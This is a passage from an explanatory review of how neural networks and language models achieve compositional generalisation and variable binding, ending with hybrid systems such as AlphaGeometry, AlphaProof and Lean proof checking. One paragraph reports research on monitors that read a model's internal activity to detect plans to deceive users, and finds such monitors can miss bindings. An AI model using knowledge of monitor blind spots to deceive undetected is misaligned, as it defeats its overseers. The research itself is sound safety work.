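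|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The match in the first row partly reflects how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers in the training data with typical human mistakes, in about the proportion that people made them, so the network learned roughly how often to be wrong. The best of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. A symbolic model given the rules and a tendency to make human-like mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. The network predicted them better than the symbolic model in a second task, in which 29 people guessed what unknown phrases might mean without any examples.

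The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" test. Lake and Baroni kept changing which word had which meaning during training, and the error rate fell from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. On the length test, the network still got every command wrong.

### Did the practice supply the answer?

Critics objected that training a network on 100,000 rule-governed languages gives it what needed explaining. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of the 200 languages reserved for validation combined operations in a way that had already appeared in training, if one ignores which word names which colour or operation. The network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the phrases correctly on its three worst languages.

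Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network on 100 randomly generated phrases in the language that people had learned, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. Changing the assignment should make no difference. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 16% when the colour that appeared only on its own was yellow and 62% when it was green.

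Their most telling experiment resembles Marcus's test with odd numbers. During training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "fep" so that it repeated its word a different number of times. The network could learn to repeat a word two to eight times, less reliably for the higher numbers, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times, or even once. New networks trained without any operations that produced four circles could not reliably learn to repeat a word four times either.

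Lake and Baroni had themselves written that the method does not extend to tasks unlike those in training. They attributed the systematic behaviour to practice rather than to the network's design. Children may also become systematic through practice, though without the 100,000 artificial languages used to train the network. This account is close to what Chalmers had asked connectionists for in 1993, when he called for both a property that makes networks systematic and an explanation of how they acquire it. But the property so far covers only a narrow family of tasks, and Goodale and Mascarenhas repeat the old objection that producing systematic behaviour does not explain it. Nobody has yet tested people on the new phrases, so how many they would get wrong is also unknown.

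### Language models and written steps

A large language model gets varied practice from its training text, without anyone designing the tasks. Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 their colour task in 2023, and it scored 58%. Models have improved greatly since, and researchers now mostly study the conditions under which a model recombines its skills.

Earlier models were sensitive to wording. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reviews evidence that minor changes in a question's format can drastically alter accuracy, even when the meaning stays the same. It also cites the finding that models trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". This failure concerns facts recalled from training, since models can usually reverse a statement given in the prompt.

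Problems with more parts remain harder. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds questions about networks of points and links out of one to four simpler tasks:

| How the models worked | One task | Four tasks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for a computer to run | 58.2% | 38.2% |
| Reasoning in text | 33.5% | 21.0% |

These are averages over 15 models for code and 16 for text, so they do not show what the best model can do. The decline is also smaller than it seems, because a model with a 58.2% chance of getting each of four independent tasks right would get all four right only 11% of the time. The scores show that longer problems give models more chances to make mistakes, and they give little reason to think that combining the tasks is itself the obstacle. Code did better at every size because the computer carries out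 the steps without mistakes.

The clearest recent evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained models to apply operations to strings, such as reversing a string, rotating it or removing duplicates. In one experiment, an operation appeared in training only by itself, as "jump" had in SCAN. Models that wrote out each intermediate result used that operation accurately in nine-step sequences. Models that had to answer directly did poorly, whichever operation the researchers had trained by itself.

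Writing out intermediate steps also helped models solve longer problems than those in training. Models trained on sequences of three steps, or a mixture of three and five, did well on longer ones, but training on single steps alone was not enough. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each piece of its output, so it helps to write down intermediate results, which turns a nine-step problem into nine short ones, each similar to those in training. Without the written steps, the models learned superficial patterns that held only for the training sequences.

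How much a model can recombine depends heavily on its training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that larger models and more data can help models generalise to new combinations if the training examples cover enough of the possibilities, and other work showing that such coverage is not always sufficient. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the usual way of training reasoning models, first to imitate worked solutions and then through practice with rewards for correct answers. They argue that the worked solutions supply the skills and that the practice separates these into parts a model can reuse. In their experiments, models generalised better after training on solutions that combined several skills than after learning each skill in isolation.

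## How do language models bind variables internally?

Researchers cannot tell from test scores alone whether a network has learned a rule or memorized fragments, so in the 2020s they have looked inside trained networks. They mainly use interventions, changing part of a network's activity while it runs and checking whether its answer changes as their theory predicts.

### How attention links two words

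The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own vector. Each layer adds something to every vector. Attention heads in each layer carry information from one token's vector to another's.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. A token's query works as a search term, its key as the heading under which other tokens can find it, and its value as the content they receive. The head multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Apart from a scaling factor, the share that each token contributes is

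share = exp(its score) / Σ exp(all scores)

The first token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. In a language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose the text is "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" and an earlier layer has copied each person's name onto the food that follows. The key at "jam" is then Pete's pattern, (1, 0), and the key at "pie" is Ann's, (0, 1). The query at the end of the question is (0, 4), which matches Ann's pattern. The scores are 0 for "jam" and 4 for "pie", so if we ignore the other words, "jam" gets a share of 1.8% and "pie" 98.2%. The end of the question therefore receives almost entirely the value for "pie". If the text had paired Ann with jam, the same learned weights would have retrieved "jam".

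In most earlier networks, connection strengths stayed fixed while the network ran, so temporary links required extra mechanisms. Touretzky and Hinton added bind units, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde used the timing of signals. A transformer computes the link between two tokens anew for each text by multiplying one activity by another. Hinton's mapping units of 1981 also multiplied activities, but a person had decided what each unit stood for. Each token in a transformer has its own vector, so the names Pete and Ann don't have to share one set of units, and the working memory grows with the text.

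The design makes such lookups possible, but training determines what the keys and values contain. Nobody can work that out just by reading billions of weights.

### Labels that tie a name to a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives each pair an arbitrary label and adds it to the vectors of both members:

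Alice + n₁, France + c₁, Bob + n₂, Thailand + c₂

Here n₁ is the first label as it appears on names, and c₁ is the same label as it appears on countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

The theory predicts that swapping the labels will swap the answers. By averaging over 500 texts, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁. They added it to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should leave France with Bob's label and Thailand with Alice's. The table shows how often Meta's LLaMA-30b then gave the answer that was correct for the original text:

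| Change to the activity | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the labels on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the labels on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

The second swap undid the first, as expected if only a match between labels matters. Random vectors had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change.

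The labels also carried over between tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in texts with three pairs, the model could only guess. Replacing them with labels from a task about fruit restored accuracy to 80%, and labels from a task about coloured shapes restored it to 71%, compared with 88% for the model's own labels and 33% for chance. Labels from short biographies raised it only to 47%. Every large enough model in two families, LLaMA and Pythia, used such labels, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items in another way.

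These labels resemble the phases in SHRUTI, Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network. In both, things that belong together carry the same temporary mark, which has no meaning of its own, and marks that are too close together become hard to distinguish. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

### Finding an item in a long list

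Feng and Steinhardt worked with two or three pairs, where a label does little more than number them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists. They distinguished three ways a model might find an answer: by the position of the right pair in the list, by the word in the question, or by a direct pointer to the answer.

To separate them, they ran a model on two texts. The first pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They then copied the activity at the end of the second question into the run on the first text, just before the model fetched its answer. The new answer reveals what the copied activity contained:

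| Content of the copied activity | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| "the second pair" | jam |
| "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| "pie" | pie |

With 20 pairs, position reliably determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers, and many of the others fell on pairs close to the right position, which suggests that the position signal was imprecise there. The model relied mainly on the other two methods for these middle pairs. Models need the direct pointer because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so a search for "tea" cannot find Tim by his key.

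Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A simple calculation combining the three signals matched the models' predicted next words with 95% agreement. This mechanism is messier than a variable in a computer program, which has one address and works equally well anywhere in memory. It may also help explain why models tend to lose track of items in the middle of a long text.

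### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how variable binding developed in a transformer with 38 million weights as it trained on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a request for the value of one variable. Finding that value can take up to four steps, and the program also contains irrelevant lines.

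The network learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit and answered about 12% of problems correctly. It then jumped to 56% by guessing the number on the first or second line, which is often correct because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, it began to follow the chains and reached more than 99.9%.

To trace how the value moves through the network, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the altered program, and copied single vectors from that run into the original one. If the network then answered with the new number, the copied vector must have held the value. In the example above, the value moved over successive layers from the "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests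 a general operation rather than a separate one for each step. Swapping only the small part of the vectors that encoded numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the part that encoded variable names did so in 87%.

The network kept its earlier guessing shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent that number straight to the end, and the mechanism for following chains overrode this shortcut only when necessary. In the longest chains, the copying method lost the signal partway, so the explanation of how the network handles them is incomplete. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs. As with SCAN's random split, the high score shows that the network can handle programs like those it was trained on, but not whether it can follow longer chains.

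### Heads that handle "same as the first"

Marcus had argued that a mind needs operations over variables to recognise that "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" share a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave this kind of problem to Llama3-70B, a large open model. After two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random words, the model had to complete a third, and it got 95% right. They found three groups of attention heads that divide the work:

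1. In the early layers, heads at the last word of each example find the matching earlier word. They pass on where that word stood, with little about which word it was. For "ga ti ga", the result is roughly "same as the first".
2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt collect this result from the two complete examples and predict that the next word will also be "same as the first".
3. In the late layers, heads look up the first word of the unfinished example and produce it.

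An attention head can bind variables because it searches by key and returns the matching value, so it can use one piece of information to find another, as a computer program does with a pointer.

Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts. Corresponding examples in the two prompts ended in the same word but followed different patterns. Copying the outputs of the first two groups of heads from one prompt to the other moved the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Copying the outputs of the third group changed which word it produced. When they switched off the heads in any of the groups, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer quickly dropped to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

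This is the closest thing to an operation over variables that anyone has found in a large model. But the variables are not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models sometimes reason differently about the same problem when its content changes. The task was also very simple, with only two possible patterns.

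### Replacing a network's code with a formula

Feng and Steinhardt's labels are added to the vectors for individual words, which is enough when each vector holds a single item. A vector that holds several items needs something like Smolensky's tensor products. This raises the question of whether networks learn something like tensor products without being designed to use them.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, developed a way to test whether recurrent networks represent sequences with tensor products. They trained networks to read up to six digits, encode them in one vector and write them out again. They then fitted filler and role vectors whose tensor products best approximated these vectors, and fed the approximations to the half of the network that writes the digits. When each digit's role was its position counted from both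 ends, the network reproduced more than 99% of the sequences correctly, compared with 87% when positions were counted only from the left and 11% when counted only from the right.

The method showed less structure in four networks that encoded English sentences. Giving every word the same role worked almost as well as giving words different roles, so the networks recorded mainly which words were present. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the training tasks had not required the networks to record more than that. A follow-up, *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019), used a program to learn the roles in a network trained on SCAN. Edits based on those roles changed the network's output as predicted.

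By 2026, the method had a name, DISCOVER, and McCoy and colleagues applied it to transformers as well. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs and record the vectors it produces.
2. Propose a list of fillers and roles for each input.
3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, a table of weights W and a constant b so that W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
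4. On new inputs, replace the network's own vectors with the output of the formula, let the rest of the network run, and count how often it still gives the right answer.

The formula is restrictive enough to be tested. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the code for QMZ minus the code for QS plus the code for VS must equal the code for VMZ. Most ways of turning sequences into vectors do not have this property.

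McCoy and colleagues first trained ten copies each of four kinds of small network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When they replaced the networks' vectors with approximations that used each letter's position counted from both ends, at least 97% of answers were still correct on average in every combination of network and task, and more than 99% in all but one. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse despite having 729 roles instead of 21, so the good fit was not just a result of having many adjustable numbers. For sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter, giving every letter the same role worked reasonably well.

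### Seven language models and one in detail

A language model has a vector for every token in every layer, so it is less obvious which vectors to imitate. McCoy and colleagues first chose the vector at the full stop, the earliest point at which a model could have gathered the whole sentence into one vector. For seven open models, from GPT-2 to more recent versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, they trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from that vector alone. The network was always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and it usually reproduced more than half of the longer, more varied sentences word for word.

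The formula could also replace the models' vectors here, and for the varied sentences it worked better than the originals. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the separate network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a noisy version of a structure that the formula makes exact. That is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct list of words and positions, so it can restore details that the model has lost. Positions in the sentence worked better as roles than grammatical roles did, even when the separate network had to produce a grammatical analysis, so the vector at the full stop seems to record word order more than grammar.

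In these tests the separate network did the reading, so they don't show whether the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS, in all 25 layers and for every token that varied between problems, and let the model answer. They used six tasks from four domains. The arithmetic task had problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, the logic task asked which conclusion follows from two premises, and the code task asked for the result of a short Python program. The three language tasks were to rewrite a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question.

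The unmodified GPT-OSS got 76% of the logic problems right and at least 94% on each of the other tasks. Replacing its vectors using the best set of roles lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. In that set, each token's vector holds the token and all the tokens before it, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the subject" or "second letter in list x". Roles that limited each vector to its own token did worse.

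### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can replace one part with another. Suppose GPT-OSS reads "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues subtract the code for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and add the code for "clever" as an adjective describing the object, in every vector that should contain it. The model then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

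They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect. Changing −2 + 3 × −4 into −2 + 8 × −4, which changes the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8% of the time. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a phrase such as "next to the editor" worked 89% of the time. When they edited only the vector of the word being changed, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while the structure of the sentence is spread over the tokens that follow.

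An edit that moves "clever" might only change its place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves from the fifth word to the eighth but changes its grammatical role in different ways. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. For sentences with phrases such as "behind the tutor", the other sentence's edit worked at most 7% of the time, while the right edit worked at least 94% of the time. For sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops", the other sentence's edit worked up to 61% of the time, so the model's representation of those sentences mixes grammar with word order.

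### Words in roles that the formula has not seen

The formula could fit well even if the network stored an unrelated code for each combination, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised this possibility in 1988. McCoy and colleagues tested for it by leaving out certain combinations when they fitted the formula. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in other positions but never as the subject of a sentence. The formula can predict the right code for the missing combination only if the network builds its codes from reusable parts.

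If the codes were unrelated, the best possible strategy would be to place the words it knows and guess the order of the rest, which gives 1/n! for n unseen combinations. With two, that is 50%. These are the results for GPT-OSS from the runs that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method:

| Task | Accuracy with two unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43% |
| Logic | 94% |
| Code | 100% |
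| Passive, present tense and questions | 100% each |

On further held-out combinations, accuracy was again well above chance on every task that had several of them, except arithmetic. Most of the small networks also passed, as did the full stops in all seven language models, although the earliest layer in some models did no better than chance.

The success depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions. On sentences with five unseen combinations, the three language models in the tuning runs scored 86% to 90% with the penalty and 0% without it. The penalty is legitimate because a flexible formula can memorise combinations even when the network does not, and McCoy and colleagues confirmed that the test fails on artificial networks built without reusable parts.

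The combinations in the test were new to the formula but not to the network, so passing the test does not mean that the network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues point to experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network might develop a regular code for the combinations in its training data and no sensible code for others. If so, a network can have the structured codes that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for and still lack systematicity.

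### Does the model compute with symbols?

The formula's success is evidence about the form of the vectors but leaves open how the model produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a transformer multiplies fillers by roles. For GPT-OSS, their own parsing program determined each word's role and supplied it to the formula, so the experiment did not test how the model itself works out a sentence's structure.

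They also acknowledge that a formula that fits may contain more than the network does. For example, a formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. They used the same roles for every layer, although the layers probably differ. Because Plate's convolution and most other ways of binding vectors are special cases of the formula, a good fit does not show which one a network uses. The tasks, unlike ordinary conversation, were ones that a short conventional program could solve perfectly.

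McCoy and colleagues side with Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them. About one in ten edits failed, which is consistent with this view, though some failures could come from imperfect fitting. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) goes further and argues that tensor product structure would explain why a range of other methods for interpreting networks work. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks do not need built-in symbols, but that reasoning of this kind seems to depend on their learning something similar, a conclusion both sides of the old debate can partly accept.

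Where a model stores its bindings also matters in practice. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examined a small part of a model's activity that researchers can translate into words, and that some hope to use to monitor what a model is about to do. Such a monitor would have to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, although both cases involve the same concepts. In three models with 12 to 27 billion weights, a simple classifier could read who did what almost perfectly from the full activity vectors, but it did worse with the readable part than with a random selection of the same size. Removing the readable part damaged binding in one model and had no specific effect on it in the other two. A monitor limited to the readable part would therefore have missed the bindings.

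### Objects in pictures

Binding has been less reliable in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two other leading models of the time had to list the objects in a scene. They made the most errors when many objects shared features. For example, a model shown a red square, a red circle and a blue square could report a blue circle that was not there, which is the same problem Rosenblatt described in 1961.

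Pictures, unlike text, don't give a model an order in which to number things. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use location instead. The models label an object's features by its position in the picture, whatever those features are, and binding errors occur when this labelling fails. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traced errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to attention heads selecting the wrong objects. When the model had to find a particular object, most of its attention went to other objects that shared a feature with the target.

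Researchers also lacked a way to measure binding failures separately from failures to detect the features at all. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes using one classifier to predict from a model's vectors which features are present and another to predict which objects are present. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the vectors encode the features but not which ones belong together.

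In May 2026, researchers were still finding binding errors in a small open model. It is unclear how often the best current models still make these mistakes, because the leading models in the 2024 test have since been replaced, and the later studies that traced the causes needed models whose internal activity researchers could inspect.

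## What happens when a network works with a separate logic engine?

A network that binds variables imperfectly can leave the exact work to a conventional program, an arrangement Bader and Hitzler called a hybrid system. The network proposes something, such as a step in a proof or a piece of code, and the program checks it, calculates with it or works out what follows from it. Unlike the logic in DeepProbLog, the program doesn't have to pass gradients back to the network, so researchers can use any existing solver or proof checker.

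### Adding a point to a diagram

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Its test problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

Half of the system is a deduction engine with a fixed list of rules of the form "if X, then Y", where X and Y are statements about points, such as "A, B and C lie on a line". The engine applies every rule to the known facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new follows. An algebra component does the same with equations between angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d both equal half of a + c.

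The engine can only draw conclusions about points already in the diagram. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine draws every conclusion it can without finding a proof. A language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine starts again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match, which completes the proof. On harder problems the model and the engine take turns for up to 16 rounds, and the system tracks up to 512 alternative sets of added points at once.

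Choosing which point to add is the creative step, since there are infinitely many candidates. Few human geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could read, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a conclusion concerned only points A, B and C but its proof used D, the model was trained to suggest adding D. This produced 100 million different theorems, 9 million of them with at least one added point.

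The table shows the results on 30 Olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine, with points from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, with a model trained only on proofs that add points | 21 |
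| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved more problems than the best earlier program, which had solved ten, and the trained model's suggestions let it solve 11 more. GPT-4's suggestions hardly helped, so a general language model of the time could not replace one trained on the engine's own deductions. The trained model helped most on hard problems. On a broader set of 231 problems that included textbook exercises, the engine with human rules of thumb already solved 92.2%, compared with 98.7% for AlphaGeometry.

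Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, reported that a new version of AlphaGeometry solved 42 of 50 problems, which cover all the Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024. The first version had solved 27, and they estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. The new engine alone solved 16, and the other 26 needed points added to the diagram. When the model gave only its most probable suggestion, without a search, the system solved two of these 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved nine, and the rest took long searches with several models. The engine makes this guessing practical because a useless point takes only a few seconds to test and can't make a false proof pass.

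The eight failures appear to come from limits in the symbolic half of the system. Its language cannot express six of the problems, which involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The other two need advanced techniques that the engine lacks, though longer proofs without them may exist. Chervonyi and colleagues also asked the model to write whole proofs without the engine. It completed none, but most of its individual steps were valid, which they took as a sign that language models might one day write proofs without an engine.

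### Learning from a proof checker

AlphaGeometry's engine covers one small branch of mathematics. Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs, covers far more. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", a user gives Lean commands called tactics. One tactic names P, Q and the assumption. Another splits the goal "Q and P" into two goals, Q and P, each of which follows from half of the assumption. The kernel then confirms that the proof holds whatever P and Q stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn found this generality missing from a network of labelled nodes.

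Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its 3-billion-weight network reads the current goals as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and explores the most promising results. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search must prove all of them, so it starts with the one that looks hardest.

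AlphaProof's network learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The main phase was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever works. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and only the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted went back into training. Mistranslations did little harm, since a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

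For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on the spot. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on them. The table shows how results on past competitions improved with computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam (university) problems solved |
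|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

Hubert and colleagues could not test AlphaProof without Lean, because Lean supplies its only reward, but they could measure the effect of learning separately from that of search. After training, the network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

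At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model guessed 500 answers to each of these and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

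Human experts had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. They spent the whole of the first day unable to translate one combinatorics problem. DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. But in an earlier test on 50 past Olympiad problems, it had translated only 60% correctly at the first attempt, and only a third of the combinatorics problems.

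### Gold medals without an engine

A year later, Google DeepMind stopped using a separate logic engine. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that a Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs.

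An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score without tools or internet access. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, three former medallists graded its proofs, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing when answering, and said OpenAI had not used a task-specific method. Google prepared its model more specifically, including with extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

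These results showed that a language model can reason at this level without a logic engine, contrary to what the 2024 experiments had seemed to show. Experts also no longer had to translate the problems. But people had to read every proof to find out whether it was correct, which is manageable for six problems but much harder for a proof that fills thousands of pages.

### Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

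Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had put the complete argument into a form a computer could check. In August 2026 Anthropic gave the job to a team of Claude agents, which finished in 11 days. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who examined the result, told Anthropic that the proof assumes nothing except the axioms of mathematics.

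Anthropic's technical report says that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They worked through Prove2Me, a platform built by a Columbia University group. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Many agents can work at once because each can use another's theorem without reading its proof. A badly chosen intermediate statement may be useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false once Lean has accepted its proof.

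People had already found the main argument for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents translated it and filled in its gaps. In another case, agents found the argument themselves. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that 10,000 OpenAI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, and that Lean had checked the result. Lean's check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

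That confidence has two limits. First, a checker is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since fixed, that let a bogus short proof appear to pass. Anyone can guard against this by rerunning a proof through a repaired version or a separately written checker. Second, Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means, which is harder to check automatically. A mathematician can read the one-line statement of Fermat's theorem at a glance, but the statement of the Navier–Stokes result is harder to check because it depends on formal definitions, such as that of a smooth solution.

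### Getting the question right

Most questions are not written as formal statements, so a language model often has to translate them for a solver. This division of labour looks attractive given the logical errors language models make. In the lecture *Neurosymbolic AI*, Szeider (2026) contrasts the strength of modern satisfiability solvers with a 2024 test in which language models made errors on 29% to 90% of logical rules, depending on the model. Program-aided language models apply the same idea to calculation by turning a problem into Python code, letting the computer run it, and putting the result back into words.

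If the model mistranslates a problem, the solver solves the wrong problem. Suppose Ann has three more apples than Ben and they have 11 together. The correct equations are a = b + 3 and a + b = 11, so Ann has seven. If the model writes b = a + 3 instead, the solver correctly solves the equations it was given and returns four for Ann, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes how Gary Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question into the logical language of Cyc, Lenat's huge database of common-sense rules. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right and at first amazed Lenat's team. Its grammar was good, but GPT-3 had put the wrong item in a role, so the translation implied, among other errors, that the date was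 touching the object.

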